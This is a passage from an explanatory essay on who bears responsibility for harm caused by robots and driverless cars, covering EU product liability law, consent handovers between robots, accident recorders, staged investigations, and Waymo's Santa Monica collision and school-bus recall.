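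Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, so a company that supplies the policy for another firm's robot can itself be liable. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that courts deciding whether a product is defective will consider its ability to keep learning after release and the effect of the manufacturer's updates. This removes much of the difficulty of assigning liability when a robot leaves the factory in good order and later learns something dangerous. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a product remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can update it. Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape* adds that a manufacturer may be liable for failing to provide a necessary patch.

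If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim compensation from the importer, the manufacturer's authorised representative or, failing those, the firm that handled storage and shipping. This matters for humanoids because many come from China. A firm that substantially modifies a robot outside the manufacturer's control is also liable as a manufacturer, and Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* says such changes can include software updates and reconfiguration. A rental company that loads its own high-kick routine onto a robot could therefore be liable in the same way.

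The directive generally does not cover services. If a home robot spills hot water because its policy failed, the family has a product claim. If it spills the water because a teleoperator was careless, the family may have to rely on national law about negligence and employers. They may not know which claim they have until they see the company's records.

The directive also helps with that. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Cutajar's *Defective By Design* (2026) notes that courts may also require the company to present the evidence in a form people can understand, rather than, for example, as a million lines of joint angles.

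Courts will also presume that a product was defective in three situations:

1. The company fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered.
2. The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal or foreseeable use.

A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence. A family could use the third presumption, which covers obvious malfunctions, if a care robot suddenly threw its arm sideways while lifting someone. It would help less if the robot had moved smoothly but to the wrong place, because the malfunction might not be obvious.

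The directive still leaves a gap like the one Matthias described. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. States may remove this defence only under strict conditions. A robot maker might argue that no existing test could have revealed how its policy would behave in one unusual room. But it would have to show that nobody could have discovered the defect itself, which is harder if the company already knows that its policy fails unpredictably in new rooms.

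Many member states have been slow to write the directive into national law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, and ten others, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Spain in October as still at an early stage. Ireland's government said it would meet the 9 December deadline, but Matheson found on 4 December that it had not published even a draft. Delay can hurt victims, because a person generally can't use a directive against a private company until the state has made it part of national law. The old rules will also keep covering older products for about ten years, so two people injured by similar robots on the same day may have different rights.

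The EU had planned a second law to make negligence claims about AI easier, but the European Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). So claims against a careless deployer, such as a mall or a care home, still depend on each country's ordinary law.

### Rented robots

The Chinese rental firm in the Linyi case paid voluntarily, under contracts that seldom specified who was responsible for an accident.

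A clearer contract would help the firms more than the victims. The mall and the rental firm can agree on which of them bears a loss, but their agreement doesn't bind a child who never signed it. Under the Chinese Civil Code, the child's family can claim for a defective robot from either the maker or the seller, and whichever pays can recover the money from the other if the other was at fault. If the family claims against the organiser, the contract determines whether the organiser or the rental firm pays in the end. The contract is most useful if it also settles practical matters, such as who chooses the routine, who supplies the barrier and who may stop the show.

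Insurance can guarantee that money is available to compensate the child, but only if the policy covers liability and not just damage to the robot. A mall should therefore ask the rental firm what its policy covers and whether it still applies after somebody changes the software. Insurers could also improve safety, for instance by charging more for kicking routines without a solid barrier, though they would need good accident records to set such prices.

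### What payment leaves open

Compensation without fault is useful because an injured person needs treatment whether or not anyone was careless, and shouldn't have to understand neural networks to get it. A manufacturer can spread the cost over everyone who buys its robots, which is fairer than making one family pay it.

New Zealand has taken this idea furthest. Since 1974 a public scheme has paid for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return people mostly can't sue for compensation. But people there evidently still care who was at fault. The country prosecutes dangerous drivers and negligent employers, and its courts can award damages to punish outrageous conduct.

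*Benavides* separates the two questions in a similar way. Strict liability could justify the $42.57 million in compensatory damages even if Tesla had been careful. The $200 million in punitive damages requires that Tesla deserved severe blame, and most of the dispute about it concerns what the company knew and how it behaved. If the appeals court cancels only the punitive damages, it will have decided that the evidence doesn't meet a very demanding standard, not that Tesla was blameless.

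Strict liability can make the moral question harder to answer. A company that expects to lose can pay early, admit nothing and avoid a trial at which its engineers would have to explain their choices. The family gets its money sooner, which may be what it needs most, but nobody learns why the robot failed. The fault may also injure other people, since a company that treats injuries only as a cost will leave it unfixed if paying claims is cheaper. A settlement could include an explanation and a promise to correct the fault, and regulators could require a company to report what went wrong even after it has paid.

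## Finding out who was responsible: records, investigations and audits

A company can report what went wrong only if somebody kept the evidence, and some of the most useful evidence dates from before the robot started work. In Linyi, for example, it would help to know whether anybody was assigned to check that the kicking routine could stop.

### Before the robot starts work

A responsibility map is a written list of the dangers a robot brings to a particular place, with the people who can act on each one, the people who must, and what they need to know. A mall that rents a dancing humanoid might start with three dangers:

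| Danger | Who can act | Who must act | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child crosses the barrier | The operator, if the stop works in time | The operator | How long the robot takes to stop |
| The routine can't stop partway | The manager who chooses the routine | The same manager | What happened when someone pressed stop in a rehearsal |
| An update changes how the robot moves | The manufacturer, and the rental firm if it can refuse updates | Both | What changed, before the next show |

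If a firm makes the operator responsible for stopping a robot's kick but the operator can't stop it, the firm has planned a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a failure they couldn't prevent. The firm can still choose another routine. If only the manufacturer knows how long the robot takes to stop, someone has to tell the operator. A firm could also misuse a map of responsibilities by giving every duty to its most junior employee, so the people it names should be able to keep the robot switched off.

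A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. For a hospital delivery robot, the argument might be that it moves slowly and stops before it reaches a patient, and the evidence might be braking tests with a full load on a wet floor. After an accident, investigators can look for the false step in the argument and ask who vouched for it. If the tester faked the results, the tester bears much of the responsibility. If the tests were sound but covered only wards without glass doors, investigators would question whoever moved the robot to a ward that had them.

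The company usually writes its own safety case and wants it to succeed, so someone independent should try to refute it. Someone also has to review the safety case after every update.

### Permission that passes from robot to robot

A person's permission can lose its meaning when one robot passes a task to another. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, imagines a patient who agrees to let a robot nurse help with daily care. The robot nurse requests a medicine delivery from a pharmacy robot, which assigns a bedside robot to give the medicine. Three hours after agreeing to "daily care", the patient faces a robot that has a pill but no information about what the patient agreed to.

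Haklidir proposes storing each permission as a record of who gave it, for which actions, where, for how long and with what exceptions. The record also states whether a robot may pass the permission on, and the default is that it may not. Before acting, the robot calculates a risk score:

Γ = α·I + β·t + γ·D + λ·A

I is how irreversible the action is, t is the time since the person agreed, D is the number of handovers and A is how vague the permission was. Each is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights α, β, γ and λ add up to 1. Haklidir gives irreversibility a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. The pill rates 0.6 for irreversibility, 0.375 for time, 0.6 for handovers and 0.3 for vagueness. Multiplying each rating by its weight and adding the results gives

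0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495

The threshold in this example is 0.45, so the robot has to ask the patient again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot can go ahead. Highly irreversible actions, such as throwing away someone's belongings, require fresh permission whatever the score.

The score is a weak safeguard by itself. If the bedside robot had arrived after one hour instead of three, the score would have been 0.445, just under the threshold, even though the patient had never agreed to take medicine from a robot. A separate part of Haklidir's design checks whether the action is on the list of permitted actions, and this simple check is more useful than the formula. Haklidir has not yet built the system, and warns that people who get too many requests will approve them without thinking.

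The same check is worthwhile when the chain includes people. Suppose a care home resident agrees that a robot may lift her while a nurse watches, and the nurse hands that task to a remote supervisor. Somebody should ask the resident again, because she agreed to a different arrangement. If nobody does and she falls, a record of the handovers would show who changed it.

### What a recorder should keep

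In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They call it an ethical black box because they think it would be irresponsible to put a robot among people without one. Winfield argues in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* that the law should require it.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a draft standard for the device. Data can flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect what the robot does. The recorder can store three kinds of information, each with the date and time:

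- what the robot's sensors detected
- the position the robot ordered for each motor, and the position the motor reached
- what the robot decided, and why

A log of the software's commands helps investigators distinguish a faulty control policy from a faulty part. If a robot's arm hits someone and the log shows that the software commanded the movement, they should question the developers. If the software commanded the arm to stay still, they should examine the motor.

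The draft standard requires the name and contact details of a responsible person, but apart from the time and a few technical fields, every entry about what the robot did, including its decisions, is optional. Some flexibility makes sense, since a robot without touch sensors can't record touch. But every robot sends commands to its motors, and a recorder that left out those commands could be almost useless and still meet the draft standard.

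*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) suggests that a recorder could reveal more, because a log of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. That may be true of a robot that follows written rules, but the policy of the dancing humanoid described earlier produces only a correction for each joint, so there is no reasoning to log.

Investigators can still experiment on a policy they can't read. If the company kept the sensor readings and can restore the exact version of the policy, engineers can run it on those readings, then change one thing, such as the child's position, and see whether the robot's movement changes. This would show whether the policy responded to the child at all. But the draft makes even the robot's version number optional, so the company may not be able to identify which version to restore.

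Recorders also raise a privacy problem, because the draft allows them to save sound clips and camera images. Few people would mind if a robot at a mall kept a few minutes of video, but a robot that lifts people at home might keep pictures of someone getting out of the bath.

The draft has the recorder overwrite its oldest data when its memory is full, which limits how much it holds but can destroy evidence. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) imagine a grandmother who collapses at home while her robot, which should have called for help, wanders around until a neighbour finds her. If the robot's memory were small, it could overwrite the data from her fall before anyone found her. It also couldn't protect that data if it never detected the fall.

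A sensible compromise would be to keep movement data for weeks and images for a much shorter time. For a humanoid with 29 joints, recording the commanded and actual position of each joint 50 times a second takes about a gigabyte a day. This data would still reveal when the grandmother got up, but much less about her than video would. The images could stay encrypted on the robot until she or a court released them.

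IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from the engineering body IEEE, sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups that need information about a robot: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and experts in legal cases. A care robot could score well for users because it explains what it is doing, but 0 for investigators because it keeps no log. A care home can use the levels to specify what it wants from a manufacturer, but someone still has to decide which level is high enough.

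When a remote assistant is involved, the log has to cover both ends of the connection. In Austin, NTSB investigators established what query the car sent and what the assistant answered, but judging the assistant fairly also requires knowing what the screen showed and how long the assistant had to look at it.

### Rehearsing an inquiry

In February 2024, Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged an accident in Bristol, which they describe in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024). The machine was a powered frame worn on the arms to help a worker lift boxes. Volunteers acted out the accident. All except the one playing the victim knew only their own part, so that they would see the accident for the first time, as real witnesses do. Two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved.

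In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul argues with his supervisor, Mike, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used his exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul's manager advises him to take a break, but he goes back to work without waiting for another supervisor. A box then falls on his face. He says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting himself. The manager thinks Paul was upset and probably made a wrong movement.

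The recorder's readings all dropped to zero at the time of the accident, and the investigators concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. Without the recorder, they might have accepted the manager's explanation, since Paul had plainly broken the rules. They also counted Paul's decision to work alone as a cause, and recommended making a senior manager's instruction to stop work binding. Because they had looked beyond Paul's mistake, they also recommended redesigning the machine so that it can't freeze under a load.

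Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power failure, but they also acknowledge that a broken recorder could produce zeros. They recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is on and working. We can confirm the investigators' conclusion only because the organisers cut the power on purpose, and in a real case the manufacturer could have blamed the recorder.

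The investigators were much less sure about the argument. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul hadn't pushed Mike, but a fault had lost the data from the muscle sensors. The recorder also measured only the position of the elbows, so it might have missed a shove from the shoulder. The investigators found the log hard to read and thought afterwards that they should have examined it before interviewing witnesses. But they warned that starting with a log can mislead, because it is persuasive but covers only part of what happened.

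The same project, RoboTIPS (2025), had earlier staged inquiries into a care robot and a toy robot dog. In the dog's case, a software virus had changed its behaviour, which distressed a girl who was attached to the toy. The investigators correctly worked out the care robot's role and the cause of the dog's misbehaviour. The results are encouraging, but the organisers had written scenarios with an answer to find. In the exoskeleton case the manufacturer also helped to plan the exercise, whereas the grandmother's family would have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill.

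### Reports and investigators

Investigators can only examine accidents they hear about, and the figures on robot accidents are poor. For a 2020 paper, Winfield and colleagues searched a US government list of workplace accidents since 1984 and found 43 involving robots, 29 of them fatal, though another US agency counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 alone. The researchers knew of only one accident with a shopping mall security robot, which bruised a child's leg, and they knew of it from a newspaper report.

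The rules are stricter for driverless cars. Under a 2021 standing order, their operators must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. But passing a stopped school bus isn't a crash, and media reports prompted NHTSA's first inquiry into that problem, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Hospitals and airlines also investigate near misses. Staff in England's National Health Service report over two million safety incidents a year, of which only about 50,000 cause moderate or severe harm or death. A similar duty for robots could cover a kick that passes close to a child. The operator could then fix the barrier before a robot kicked anyone.

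Two agencies, NHTSA and the NTSB, usually investigate serious problems with driverless cars in the United States. NHTSA can bring about a recall, while the NTSB looks for causes and makes nonbinding recommendations. Koopman expects a final NTSB report to take 12 to 24 months and notes that NHTSA has often failed to respond satisfactorily to the NTSB's recommendations. The recommendations are still useful because a company that ignores one can't later claim it wasn't warned.

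Accident investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. They examine every layer of protection, including training, alarms, management and regulation, to find out why each one failed. This is the best way to avoid stopping at the nearest human error, though it doesn't guarantee that people will assign blame fairly. In Tempe, the NTSB criticised Uber's management as well as the driver, but only the driver was convicted.

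Safety investigators usually leave it to others to assign blame. In European aviation, the information they collect in a major inquiry may not be used to punish people or sue companies, so that witnesses can speak openly. This is a good rule, because a supervisor who fears losing her job may not admit that she looked away. But an injured family then needs another way to get the evidence, such as the court-ordered disclosure in the EU's new product rules.

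### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into 24th Street, where five cars were queueing in the opposite direction. The girl got out of the last car in the queue and hurried across the road, passing between that car and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked, but hit her near its right headlight when she was almost past it. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

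Waymo adds in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car slowed to under 6 miles per hour before it hit her. Using its own model, the company estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

| Question | Answer so far | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How fast was the car going before it braked? | 17 mph | The NTSB and Waymo agree |
| What was the speed limit? | 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone | NTSB |
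| Where did the girl come from? | Between two cars in a queue | Video from the school and the car |
| How fast was the car going when it hit her? | Under 6 mph | Waymo's statement; the NTSB gives no figure |
| How fast would an attentive human have hit her? | About 14 mph | Waymo's model |
| Had the car exceeded 15 mph inside the slower zone? | Not public | The car's log could settle it |
| Should it have been going more slowly? | Disputed | A judgement about duty |
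| Should Waymo have avoided the street at that hour? | Disputed | A judgement about duty |

Five days after the collision, NHTSA gave a slightly different account in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), in which the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's description of a queue is more reliable because the agency had video evidence by the time it published its account in March.

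Waymo's model represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted. In *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), Waymo says this driver doesn't exist in the human population. The model is therefore a harder test than a comparison with average drivers. If the figures are right, the car's fast reaction also made a real difference to the girl, because a moving car's energy depends on the square of its speed, and at 6 miles per hour it has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14.

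But the comparison covers only what happened after she came into view. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that it leaves out whether the car should already have slowed down. A rough calculation from Waymo's figures suggests how much this could matter. With steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Between 17 and 6 miles per hour, the fall is

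17² − 6² = 253

The square of 15 is only 225, so a car that started at 15 miles per hour and braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before it reached her. The real outcome could have been different, because a slower car would also have been further back when she ran out. But a driver with ordinary reactions can reduce the danger by slowing down beforehand, and a model that starts when the child appears doesn't account for that.

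NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo car showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. In Waymo's defence, 17 miles per hour was well below the limit, and few people would criticise a human for driving at that speed. But Koopman argues in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school run or taken another street.

Koopman has the better argument about speed. Waymo's car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school, so the company had good reason to expect children between the queueing cars. Driving at 15 miles per hour instead of 17 is an easy precaution that adds less than four seconds over 200 metres. The case for avoiding the street altogether is weaker, because parents who can't use a robotaxi may drive their children to school themselves and add to the queue.

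The car's log can show whether it was driving above 15 miles per hour inside the slower zone. If it was, Waymo's software broke a clear rule. If it wasn't, people still have to decide whether a careful driver speeds up as soon as the zone ends. More precise measurements won't answer that, because the question is how much delay drivers should accept to keep children safe.

### Evidence in the company's hands

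Waymo holds most of the evidence about the collision. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that the company should release its video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she appeared from behind the car. NHTSA asked Waymo for video starting 30 seconds before the impact, the Waymo's planned path, its predictions of where other people would go, and a short explanation of its decisions. It also asked when the Waymo had requested remote assistance and how long any delay lasted.

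The public copy of Waymo's reply shows the questions but leaves the answers blank. Waymo may still have answered them, since the regulator can have information that the public can't see. A company also has good reasons not to publish video of an injured child. But outsiders can't check the figure of 6 miles per hour or find out what assumptions produced the figure of 14.

Waymo could publish the car's speed and position for every tenth of a second, along with its model's settings, without showing the girl. Investigators should also look for evidence that the company doesn't control, such as the video they had from a school surveillance camera in Santa Monica. A home robot may have the only camera in the room, so an independent body should be able to secure a copy of its log soon after a serious injury, before the manufacturer has examined or changed anything.

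### Did the school-bus fix work?

A company that learns its robots have a dangerous fault has a duty to repair it, and somebody should check that the repair works. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether an earlier recall had worked. The recall was meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses, and the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

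Waymo explained the original fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, some that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. The feature for avoiding blocking was already there, but it caused this behaviour only after the prediction software changed. A safety case for the new release should therefore have covered how the two worked together.

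According to the form and NHTSA's records, the response went as follows:

1. On 22 September 2025, a car passed a bus in what Waymo later identified as the first known case. The company's own monitoring detected it.
2. On 17 October, NHTSA opened its first inquiry.
3. On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to send out an urgent update.
4. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed it on every affected car.
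5. On 10 December, Waymo filed the recall.

The recall therefore changed nothing on the cars, which had all received the update more than three weeks earlier. Waymo took eight weeks from the first known case to fix the whole fleet, which is fairly quick. Its decision to keep driving near school buses in the meantime is harder to defend.

Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had accepted the Austin school district's request to suspend service at school times. Waymo hadn't, and it considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But The Robot Report describes how the district had by then recorded five incidents since Waymo assured it that updates would solve the problem. In one of the incidents the district recorded, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still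 in the road.

The first violation in September may have surprised the company, but by December it knew that its cars had passed buses after it had promised a solution.

NHTSA reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when the fix was complete. The fix therefore didn't end the violations, but it may have reduced them. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 60 in the 40 school weeks after it. Most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from about 4.4 to 1.5. A fair comparison also needs the number of miles driven or buses encountered, but no national rule requires companies to report their mileage, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

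The counts also depend on how violations are detected. Koopman explains that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras that record passing cars, while Atlanta relied on people who happened to see a violation. If more districts install cameras, the number of known violations could rise even as the cars improve.

Even a large reduction would not meet Waymo's duty, because the company said the remedy would keep its cars stationary while a bus was loading. The remedy may also have fixed only one of several causes. In the January incident in Austin, the car drove on after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, and correcting the feature that avoids blocking buses would not have prevented that. In its query, NHTSA is therefore examining what caused the later incidents as well as whether the remedy was adequate.

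*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo tested its software with Austin's buses in December 2025. But a Waymo car illegally passed another bus the following month, so a successful test in a car park would be poor evidence that the problem is over. A better check would be to compare Waymo's logs with footage from the buses' cameras and publish the number of violations per thousand encounters.
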